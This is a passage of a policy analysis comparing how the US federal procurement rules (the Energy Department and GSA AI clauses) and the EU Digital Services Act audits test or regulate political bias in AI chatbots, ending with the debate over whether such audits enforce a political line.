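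The clause is unclear about who writes the test questions. It calls for results on "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", a phrase that seems to combine two drafts. It could mean that the contractor writes the tests and officials approve them, or that officials write them. The clause also sets no pass mark for neutrality. Under the letter, contracting officers should include minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance in their solicitations, but it does not suggest what difference between two letters about the minimum wage would be too large.

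The contractor must verify again that the system complies at least once a year, unless the government specifies another interval. It must give advance written notice of material changes to the model, its training data or its content moderation that are likely to affect neutrality. If officials find material instances of systematic bias, the contractor must promptly propose and carry out a remedy at no extra cost to the government.

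A contractor that fails to comply first gets a written notice and time to correct the problem. After that, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, stop using particular functions, record the failure in its evaluation of the contractor's performance, or end the contract. The evaluation may worry contractors as much as the withheld payment, because agencies consult it when they award later contracts.

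The clause does not yet cover management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run facilities such as the national laboratories and do some of the department's most important work. According to the letter, these contracts are excluded because the policy is difficult to apply to basic and applied research, and further guidance will follow. Researchers have good reasons to use models that would fail a neutrality test, for example to study political bias.

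The Pentagon issued templates of its own in October 2026. The exemption for national security systems matters more there than in most departments.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use to order goods and services, so a clause in those contracts can apply to far more vendors than one written by a single department. GSA's clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, mostly concerns the protection of government data, but its neutrality provisions changed substantially between the first draft in March 2026 and the final text that autumn.

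The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the Unbiased AI Principles. It prohibited manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", and gave no other example. It also prohibited contractors from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, but omitted the executive order's exception for users. Read literally, this ban might have stopped a contractor from training a model to write a partisan speech on request. The omission was probably an oversight, since the draft had the government test for "unsolicited" ideological content, which implies that solicited content was acceptable.

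GSA also reserved the government's right to run automated assessments at any time, using its own benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and any other factor it chose. The contractor had to provide the tools to run these tests on the system that government employees used. The tests would therefore cover the system prompt and filters as well as the model, so a vendor could not pass by submitting a cleaner version for inspection.

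The government would own the benchmarks and methods and would not have to disclose them. It could choose whether to share the results with the contractor. As in China, secrecy would make it harder to train a model specifically to pass the test, but a contractor that failed might not learn why.

Another provision of the draft would have affected political content less directly, by barring the system from refusing government requests under the vendor's own discretionary policies. Many commercial models decline some political requests under such policies, for example requests to write targeted campaign messages.

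Contractors objected strongly to the draft, especially to its ban on foreign AI components. GSA extended the comment deadline to 3 April. It told companies that it would consider their comments but not respond formally (GSA, 2026). It then rewrote the clause and published the new version on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August.

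GSA's June draft was more lenient than the earlier one on most points. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, found that only the unbiased AI provisions had become stricter. GSA had removed the phrase "commercial efforts", so contractors would have to "ensure" compliance and could no longer excuse a biased model by pointing to the developer's usual commercial practices.

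GSA also removed the reference to DEI and prohibited manipulation in favour of ideological dogma in general. It replaced the reference with a list of ways a contractor might introduce such content, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents a model retrieves before answering. Pullin and colleagues thought this change made the prohibition harder to evade. GSA also dropped the provision against refusals.

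The government still did not have to reveal its benchmarks in advance, but it would now have to reveal them if it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other concessions, including an exception for trade secrets, a cap on decommissioning costs, and written notice with a chance to fix the problem before termination.

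### What industry objected to

The June draft drew more than 75 comments, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), a report for the technology news site FedScoop. Palantir, which supplies data and AI platforms to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The company said it was "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's model does.

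Much of the criticism concerned this division of labour. A contractor may only connect an agency to a model that OpenAI or Google trained. It did not choose the training data and may not be able to see the system prompt. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents firms that sell commercial products and services to the government. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), in a passage that Will quotes, say that contractors in such roles "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". This seems right, because a contractor can test a model and stop supplying it but cannot promise how someone else's model will answer every political question.

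The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, went further in its comments and called the definition of the principles "unworkable as written". The draft prohibited contractors from intentionally introducing ideological judgments through methods such as selecting training data. The association argued that every developer selects training data intentionally, so virtually every LLM would violate the principles.

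This reading of the text is a stretch, because the draft prohibited introducing ideological judgments on purpose, and a developer can choose documents on purpose without doing that. The association has a better point about proof. A developer may remove a website because it is full of errors, but the site may also be popular with one party. If the model then leans the other way, an official could treat the choice of data as evidence of intent, and the developer would have trouble showing otherwise. A small company that builds on a model with publicly available weights would have even more trouble, because it cannot audit the decisions of whoever trained the model.

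The association also objected to the undisclosed tests. It accepted that publishing the exact questions would encourage companies to train for them, but argued that a contractor might spend heavily on neutrality, interpret the principles differently from the agency, and see the test methods only once the agency was moving to terminate the contract. The draft also set no minimum time for fixing a problem. The association predicted that companies would raise their prices to cover the risk or avoid federal contracts. It cited the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic to show that arbitrary termination was a practical concern.

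As a remedy, it proposed that the government describe its benchmarks in general terms when the parties sign the contract, and not change that description afterwards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, preferred widely available evaluation methods to "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". It also asked GSA to limit the duty to "commercially reasonable efforts".

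The smaller association's proposal is the more practical of the two. The government could tell contractors that it will compare answers to paired requests on, say, 40 policy issues for refusals, length and tone. Contractors would then know what to aim for without seeing the questions. Public benchmarks are easier to contest and compare, but developers can train for them.

Contractors also objected to disclosing changes made for other governments. The Business Software Alliance wanted GSA to drop that requirement or limit it to changes that a non-US government had requested and that differed materially from the standard product. The narrower requirement would still cover a separate version built to satisfy Chinese censors. It could miss a standard model that a company had adapted to a foreign law and sold everywhere, which might matter more to a buyer worried about foreign influence.

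### The final clause

GSA released the final text at the end of September 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) described the main changes. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its existing regulations before completing formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, reported that GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts on 6 November.

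| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | "Ensure" both | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Ban on building in partisan judgments | Yes | Yes, with a list of methods | Removed |
| Ideology given as an example | Diversity, equity and inclusion | None | None |
| Government's own automated tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
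| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | All reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

GSA gave industry most of what it had asked for on neutrality. It removed almost all mentions of "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Under the new cap, a contractor owes at most $500,000 in decommissioning costs if an agency ends a $2 million order for cause.

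Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, reacted with "Hallelujah". She told Will (2026, *'Hallelujah'*) that GSA was limited in what it could do while the executive order stood, but that the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". A GSA spokesperson described the changes more modestly, saying the agency was clarifying definitions and obligations and improving "commercial workability".

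Contractors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the Unbiased AI Principles, although the clause no longer lists them. The government also keeps its right to run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Will's reports do not define. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

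The government may therefore test a model for ideology, although the contractor's duty is to make reasonable efforts toward accuracy. Suppose an employee asks for the current minimum wage, and the model gives the correct figure but adds that it ought to be higher. An official could record the added opinion as unsolicited ideological content, but to call it a breach of the contract, the official would have to argue that it showed a lack of "objectivity". The official may not need to establish a breach, because the government can now suspend use of a model at any time. A long suspension could be nearly as bad as termination for a vendor that depends on federal customers.

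Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post for business buyers, describes the testing provision in more detail. As in the March draft, the government can run its benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users. The contractor now has to make only "best efforts" to provide the tools for this, whereas in March it had to provide them. Neither Zava nor Will mentions whether the government can still keep its benchmarks secret. This would matter to contractors because the June draft's promise to disclose the benchmarks before an adverse action was their main protection against secret tests.

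When contractors identify a change that materially increases bias in a model's answers, they must also report it within seven days. Because the deadline starts only once the contractor notices the change, a company that rarely tests for bias will rarely have anything to report.

The executive order and OMB's memorandum still apply to agencies that buy through GSA. An agency that considers the final clause too weak to satisfy them can presumably add its own terms, as the Energy Department did. One department could then hold a model's default behaviour to a strict test while another requires only reasonable effort from the vendor of the same model.

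### Vendors that grade themselves

The text of OMB's memorandum supports Merve Hickok's complaint about vendors testing themselves. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the results and method of "bias evaluations conducted by the vendor", but the memorandum does not require the agency to repeat the tests or have anyone else do so. A vendor could test its model only on topics where it does well, such as taxes and immigration, and leave out one where it does badly, such as abortion.

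The Energy Department has not really solved this problem. Its letter mentions "independent testing" and gives prompt-pair analysis as an example, but the contract clause assigns the evaluations to the contractor, and officials receive summary results only if they ask. Officials may also be able to influence the choice of questions, depending on how the unclear phrase about test suites is read.

Vendor testing makes some sense because many agencies have nobody who could design a good test of political bias, and a company that falsified its results would take a serious legal risk once the requirement is material to payment. But a vendor can choose questions that make its model look neutral without making a false statement, so the threat of a fraud claim does little to prevent this. Reports from federal employees may help more, since thousands of people using a chatbot every day will try things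 that a vendor's test leaves out. Their complaints won't be a fair sample, though, because people tend to notice a slant mainly when they disagree with it.

GSA's clause comes closest to addressing Hickok's objection because it gives agencies the right to run their own tests. It does not require them to, so an agency without the staff or the interest can rely on the vendor's documents alone.

Hickok's other criticism concerns contracts that agencies had already signed. OMB used "must" for new contracts but "should" for existing ones, which it asked agencies to modify "to the extent practicable" and, at the latest, before exercising an option to extend. Many federal contracts have a short initial term and several such options, so more of them ought to be modified as they come up for renewal. A contract with no options left can run to its end unchanged. The Energy Department adopted the same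 timetable, and GSA left decisions on existing contracts to individual contracting officers.

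## The European Union: independent audits of risks to civic discourse

The Digital Services Act regulates how a provider looks for and reduces risks to elections and public debate. It requires neither political conformity nor neutrality, so a chatbot could consistently favour higher or lower taxes without breaking the Act on that ground alone.

### Why regulate the process?

The European Commission's first argument for these duties is the size of the services they cover. In August 2026, it placed ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the Act's strictest rules. An official statement quoted by Search Engine Journal cited the services' "large impact on our citizens and society" as the reason for the extra scrutiny.

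A service with 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, can do unintended political damage. A chatbot might give voters the wrong polling date, or summarise one party's programme from the party's own website and a rival's from hostile newspapers. A ban on partisan intent, like the one in the American executive order, would miss both problems if the developer had no political aim, but a duty to look for such problems would cover them.

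Regulating the process also means officials don't have to decide which political answers are right. The EU has 27 member states with different parties and election laws, so officials would struggle to write a single approved answer on immigration and would find it even harder to defend one. Another reason to regulate the process is that the company knows its own system better than any official does.

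The European Commission's 2024 delegated regulation on audits reflects this approach. It distinguishes obligations of means, which require diligence, from obligations of results, which require a given outcome. The duty to assess risks is mostly an obligation of means, but results also matter because the measures a company takes against a risk must be effective.

Auditors still have to deal with political questions. The Act does not define "civic discourse". If a company concludes that its chatbot poses little risk to an election, the auditor must decide whether that conclusion was appropriate. The auditor can hardly do this without evidence of how the chatbot handles parties, candidates and disputed issues. The Act therefore creates demand for measurements of political influence, although it sets no limit on how much slant is acceptable.

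### From risk assessment to fine

Article 34 of the Act, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires a provider to assess its risks by the date the duties begin to apply and every year after that. The provider must also assess them before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

The risks include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being. The Act also lists "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". A chatbot that refused every question about an election would avoid some wrong answers about polling dates, but it would also keep lawful information from voters. The provider would have to assess that as a risk too, because fundamental rights include freedom of expression and media pluralism.

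Under Article 35, the provider must then adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The Act lists 11 kinds of measure, most of them changes to systems and processes. A chatbot company might link to the electoral authority's website, test answers in each language before a vote, or restrict who can edit the system prompt.

Article 37 requires the provider to pay for a yearly audit of all its due-diligence obligations under the Act, from handling complaints to labelling advertisements. The risk duties are only a small part of the audit. If the auditor recommends changes, the provider must respond in an implementation report, and it can decline to make them if it gives its reasons there.

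Article 42 requires providers to publish the audit report within three months of the audit, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Providers have released their risk assessments at the same time. The public versions can leave out confidential information that the auditor has seen.

Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that, under Article 40, vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and judge whether a provider's measures are adequate. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. Auditors can use published research of this kind as evidence that the company did not select.

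After a negative audit, the Commission must still make its own legal finding before it can fine a company, up to 6% of its global annual revenue. In November 2026, it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had identified some of the problems with its video feed but had not properly analysed them or set appropriate safeguards, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). The videos concerned sadness, self-harm and body image, and TikTok can still contest the finding. The same reasoning could apply to a company that identified risks to elections but did little to reduce them.

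### What an auditor has to do

A firm that has advised a platform on complying with the Act, or helped to run its content moderation, should not audit that platform. Under the delegated regulation, the provider must check for such conflicts before it hires an auditor, and must not influence the auditor's methods, samples or conclusions. The audit report includes the contract between them as an annex, so supervisors can check it for terms that might compromise the auditor.

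Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. For each obligation, they consider how risky the service is, how likely the company's controls are to miss an error, and how likely the auditors themselves are to miss it. A chatbot that millions of people consult before an election would probably need more testing than a shopping site, especially if the company's controls were weak.

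The Commission anticipated chatbots in these rules. Auditors of applications built on large language models should first examine the provider's controls, then choose tests based on how robust those controls are. If the controls are weak or inconclusive, auditors should combine several methods, such as examining the system's logs and running it in a simulated environment. The regulation also mentions adversarial testing, which for a chatbot would mean trying to draw out false or slanted answers. Auditors can therefore run black-box tests, and their right of access to algorithmic systems seems broad enough to allow white-box audits too.

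The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each obligation, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, it must explain why.

A weakness of the category "positive with comments" is that an auditor who has reservations about a company's own benchmarks should still find the company compliant if it meets them. Suppose a chatbot company aims to correct false statements about voting within 30 days of a complaint. It could meet this target every time and still leave an error in place throughout a four-week campaign.

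A stricter auditor would have grounds to go further, because the regulation also requires auditors to judge whether the company assessed each risk appropriately and whether its measures were effective. A 30-day target would be unlikely to pass either test. But an auditor that failed the company for this reason would have to defend its own view of how short the target should be, because there is no official figure.

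### What the published audits found

Providers published full rounds of audits in late 2024 and late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results. KPMG conducts some of these audits itself, so it has a stake in the audit system's reputation.

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
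| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative. The most common failing, found in 43% of the reports, concerned the requirement to promptly notify people who report content and explain how they can appeal. An overall opinion is therefore of almost no use for judging how a service handles elections.

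Audit results can depend heavily on the auditor's method. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024, but it had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. Its 2025 auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG counted that opinion for every obligation in the article, so a single failing could be counted several times.

The results for the risk duties look much milder. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round. Only X received any negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35. Auditors declined to give an opinion on AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The other 14 services received positive conclusions, some with comments. These counts do not separate civic discourse from the other risks. A positive conclusion on Article 34 covers risks ranging from elections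 to public health, so it may hide a weak assessment of one of those risks.

Albert found that auditors mostly checked procedure, such as whether a company had documented its assessment and linked each risk to a measure. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. They did not argue that any particular feature should have had one, which would have required them to decide what counts as a "critical impact". Albert concludes that this approach largely lets platforms define the standards by which others judge them. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), based on most of the same reports, also criticises missing audit criteria, limited testing and a reluctance to test recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see.

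Commercial ties may add to this caution. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. Even a wholly independent auditor would have had little to measure the companies against in the first year.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was less cautious. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data. It also criticised X for presenting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, only as a safeguard. FTI expected X to consider whether leaving the posts up also created a risk. FTI could make this criticism without deciding which posts were acceptable, which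 is about the best that an audit of process can do with a political subject.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the risk duties, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired another auditor, BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group, the European Contact Group, which in many cases advises auditors not to give a conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is investigating. The group says the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

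BDO followed the group's advice. In 2025, by KPMG's count, X had no negative conclusions on individual obligations, but BDO still gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. An auditor can therefore scrutinize a service less once the Commission suspects it of a breach, and investigations can last for years.

Two advocacy groups, Liberties and EPD, have also criticized the companies' own assessments of civic discourse. They compared the first two rounds and found no meaningful change in how companies described and addressed threats to elections. Companies mostly blamed outsiders and said little about the effects of their own platforms' design. They also gave no baseline figures or rates of amplification, so readers could not judge whether their measures worked. For example, a platform might report removing a million fake accounts before an election, but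 readers could not tell how much that helped without knowing how many accounts remained and how many voters saw their posts.

KPMG's account is more favourable. It describes the companies' risk frameworks as more mature in 2025, but notes gaps in documentation and subjective interpretation of the law. Both accounts can be right, because a company can improve its procedures and paperwork without measuring its effect on an election.

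### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the Act's strictest duties, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The Commission also designated Reddit and Roblox that day, bringing the number of services under these duties to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

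ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. It had averaged 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025, about a year earlier.

The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. ChatGPT fits this definition when it searches the web and summarises what it finds, but it often answers from what the model learned in training, without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation does not appear to separate these functions, so it is unclear how far OpenAI's duties extend.

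On the narrow reading, they cover only search. The Commission's designation of Snapchat gives this some support, because it covered the social network and not the messaging service. On the broad reading, they also cover the chat function, since Article 34 applies to risks from a service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for the broad reading. They add that even if it fails, Article 34 would still allow scrutiny of the underlying model, because its training and design affect the quality of the information people receive.

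Six months before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* for covering the whole product. In their view, a model that answers without searching the web does the same job as a search engine. They would also treat ChatGPT as an online platform, because users can publish customised versions of it (custom GPTs) for others to find and use.

The choice of reading would greatly affect an audit of political content. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so the narrow reading could leave more than half outside the Act. ChatGPT also determines automatically when to search, so if two voters asked the same question about a candidate, the Act might cover only one of the answers.

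The Act's wording is a problem for Lorente and Gardhouse's argument about memory, because the Act counts a search engine's users by their exposure to "indexed" information, and a model's weights are not an index in the usual sense. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that research has found models retrieving facts in a comparable way, which seems a weak basis for a legal duty. Hacker and colleagues, whom they cite, oppose the platform argument on the grounds that a platform stores what its users provide, whereas a chatbot writes its own text.

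The "related systems" argument avoids both difficulties because it does not depend on who wrote the text or how the model stores facts. It is also practical for audits, because an auditor could hardly judge how ChatGPT summarises news reports about a party without examining the model that writes the summaries.

### What a first audit of ChatGPT would have to examine

The first audit may not be public until spring 2028. Under the delegated regulation, the audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, which for OpenAI is around the start of January 2027. The auditor then has up to a year to finish, and OpenAI has three months to publish the audit. OpenAI will probably have replaced its models by then, perhaps more than once.

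OpenAI and its auditor would first have to settle whether the audit covers the chat function. The auditor would then examine which political risks OpenAI had identified. Lorente and Gardhouse suggest that ChatGPT may discourage people from checking its answers or considering other views, because it gives a single, confident answer where a search engine offers several sources to compare. A list of risks drawn up for social media might omit this one. Lorente and Gardhouse do not show that it has already harmed public debate, but the Act also covers foreseeable effects.

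Language would be a large part of the work, because the regulation requires auditors to consider regional and linguistic differences. The EU has 24 official languages, and a chatbot that describes Spanish parties accurately may do worse with Latvian ones. Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 answers about elections, spread evenly across the languages. That gives about 42 answers per language, and the margin of error on an estimated error rate $p$ would be

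$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{42}}$$

The margin of error is about 9 percentage points if a tenth of the answers are wrong, and 15 points if half are. To reduce the margin to 3 points in the first case, the auditor would need about 384 answers in each language, or more than 9,000 in all. Personalisation would raise the number further. Under the regulation, auditors should sample from the different groups of users that personalisation creates, or state their margin of error and justify it.

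The auditor would also have to trace how ChatGPT produces an answer, including which websites it searches, which it cites and how it summarizes them. The auditor would need to examine advertising too. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, OpenAI announced shortly before the designation that it would let companies advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a searchable archive of the ads.

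OpenAI must assess its risks before releasing any new feature likely to have a critical impact on them. A new model or a rewritten system prompt could plausibly qualify, since either can quickly change ChatGPT's political answers. The auditor would need to see how OpenAI decides which changes require an assessment, who approves them and what the company tests beforehand. If OpenAI claimed that a safeguard had reduced false statements about voting, the auditor would have to compare results from before and after it was introduced.

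Suppose the auditor found that ChatGPT described one party more warmly than its rivals. The Act sets no limit on this, so the auditor would ask whether OpenAI had looked for the problem, how serious the company thought it was and whether its response was reasonable. If OpenAI had its own test for political bias, the auditor would probably start from that test, which could then become the standard for judging the chatbot's bias.

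### X and Grok

The Commission is already investigating Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 26 January, announced a case on whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service. The case followed users' creation of large numbers of sexualised images with Grok, some showing children. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a risk assessment before the launch.

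The announcement mentions illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being, but not civic discourse or the political controversies caused by changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025.

On the same day, the Commission extended an older case, opened in December 2023, to cover X's move to a recommender system based on Grok (PPC Land, *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*). The recommender system may matter more for politics than the chatbot does, because it affects what people see whether or not they ask about politics.

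The Grok investigation was still unresolved on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) reported in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI will find it harder to leave ChatGPT's chat function out of its risk assessment. If the Commission lets X exclude a chatbot that appears inside X's app, other companies could narrow their assessments in the same way.

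In a separate matter, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its advertising transparency, its data access for researchers and the design of its blue checkmarks. It was the first fine under the Act. In July 2026 the Commission accepted measures that X had proposed to correct the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the December 2025 decision.

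### The censorship dispute

The Trump administration calls the Act a tool of censorship and denounced the fine on X, as Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* notes. The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee made the same charge in a July 2025 staff report, arguing that platforms tend to apply one set of content rules worldwide, so European pressure can limit what Americans say online. The argument could also apply to chatbots if developers adapt a model to European expectations and sell that version everywhere.

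Critics can find support in the Act's text, which does not define "civic discourse". Recital 84, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, directs companies to consider lawful information, including disinformation, that contributes to systemic risks. Article 35 lists changes to a service's terms among the possible remedies. A company that faces a large fine over a vaguely defined harm has reason to suppress lawful opinions that officials might dislike, even if no official asks it to.

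Defenders of the Act can point out that Article 34 also treats harm to free expression and media pluralism as a systemic risk, and that auditors must give particular consideration to fundamental rights when they judge a company's measures. Article 14 requires platforms to enforce their own rules objectively and proportionately. A company that deleted lawful political posts to reduce its election risk would therefore have to account for the risk to free expression as well. But neither the Act nor the audit regulation gives a formula for weighing the two risks against each other.

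In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge. In its statement, it mainly disputed the Commission's jurisdiction over American companies. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens, and that the Commission was enforcing them "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

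The fine on X is poor evidence of censorship because none of its three grounds concerns the opinions people may post. In early 2025 Meta relaxed its content rules to allow more derogatory language, and it described the change in its risk report for European regulators. This is evidence against the broadest censorship claim, that companies feel bound to suppress whatever the Commission dislikes, although the Commission could still object to the change.

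The TikTok case gives the critics a stronger argument. The Commission presents it as a design case, because the feed keeps showing people more of what they have already watched. But its examples of harm include long runs of lawful videos about sadness and body image. If it applied the same reasoning to political videos, officials would have to decide which lawful political content becomes harmful through repetition, and they would find it hard to do that without judging viewpoints. X's court case is unlikely to settle the question because it concerns other duties.

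## The objection that such audits enforce a political line

The Trump administration accuses the European Union of using a vague law to control speech. Critics in the United States accuse the administration of doing the same through its purchasing rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) called the 2025 executive order "a blatant attempt to censor the development of LLMs". The argument behind this charge would apply to any government that tests models for political content:

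1. A test of ideology needs an answer key, so someone has to decide which answers count as true, neutral or acceptable.
2. Whoever holds power writes the key or chooses the people who write it.
3. Developers adjust their models to the key even if nobody penalises them, because a lost contract or an investigation would cost them more than complying.

If all three premises hold, an audit enforces the politics of the government that ordered it, even when the rule asks only for neutrality.

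### How well the premises hold

Few would dispute that China's audits enforce a political line, since the national standard lists incitement of separatism among the things a model must not produce. The American case is less clear. A prompt-pair test can compare two letters about the minimum wage without anyone deciding what the minimum wage should be, but someone still has to choose the pairs. A tester who asks for one letter supporting childhood vaccination and another opposing it, and expects equal enthusiasm, has decided that the subject has two respectable sides. Leaving the subject out is also a decision. So the test may not need a list of right answers, but it does need a political judgment about which disagreements are legitimate.

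Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, pointed to the text of the executive order, which lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as concepts to keep out of models, but no right-wing equivalents. In an article carried by Jewish World Review, Jain said he suspected officials would call any information about transgender care "woke", saying "that's inherently a point of view". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, added to the impression that the order targets one side when he told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal law and policy institute, concluded that the policy would in reality require companies "to conform to the administration's ideology".

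Critics on the right worry more about how future administrations will use the order. R Street, a free-market think tank, objected that it leaves "this and future administrations wide leeway" to interpret bias as they see fit. A later president could keep the neutrality principle unchanged and decide that scepticism about climate change is the ideological dogma to root out. R Street also quoted Greg Lukianoff, head of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. He said that letting the government decide what such principles mean in practice is "where things always get hairy".

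Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who welcomed GSA's final clause, makes the narrower complaint that the neutrality requirement is unworkable. Her complaint still supports the objection. If no vendor can be sure of complying, an official can find fault with almost any of them, and the choice of which vendor to pursue may matter more than the wording of the rule.

The premise about developers is the most contestable. EFF argued that lucrative contracts push companies to add features or biases they would not otherwise add, and that these "often roll down to the user". Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, predicted a "massive influence in the industry", in WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*. The law firm Baker Botts described one way this could happen. State laws increasingly require companies to test AI systems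 for demographic bias, and under GSA's first draft clause an official might have treated such testing as prohibited ideological content. A cautious company might have cut back its testing before anyone complained. But R Street thought the order unlikely to alter the market, because it does not directly regulate how anyone builds or uses a model.

### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In June 2025 the group MRC Free Speech America asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, disliked the results. In July his office sent letters to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

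In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) said that three chatbots had ranked President Trump last and one had refused to answer. He found it hard to see how a chatbot trained on objective facts could reach that conclusion, given that Trump had moved the American embassy to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and has Jewish family members. These are facts, but a ranking also depends on how much weight each fact deserves, so the question has no factually correct answer, though Bailey treated it as if it did. Someone else might give more weight to a president's public remarks, or to how the number of antisemitic attacks changed during his term.

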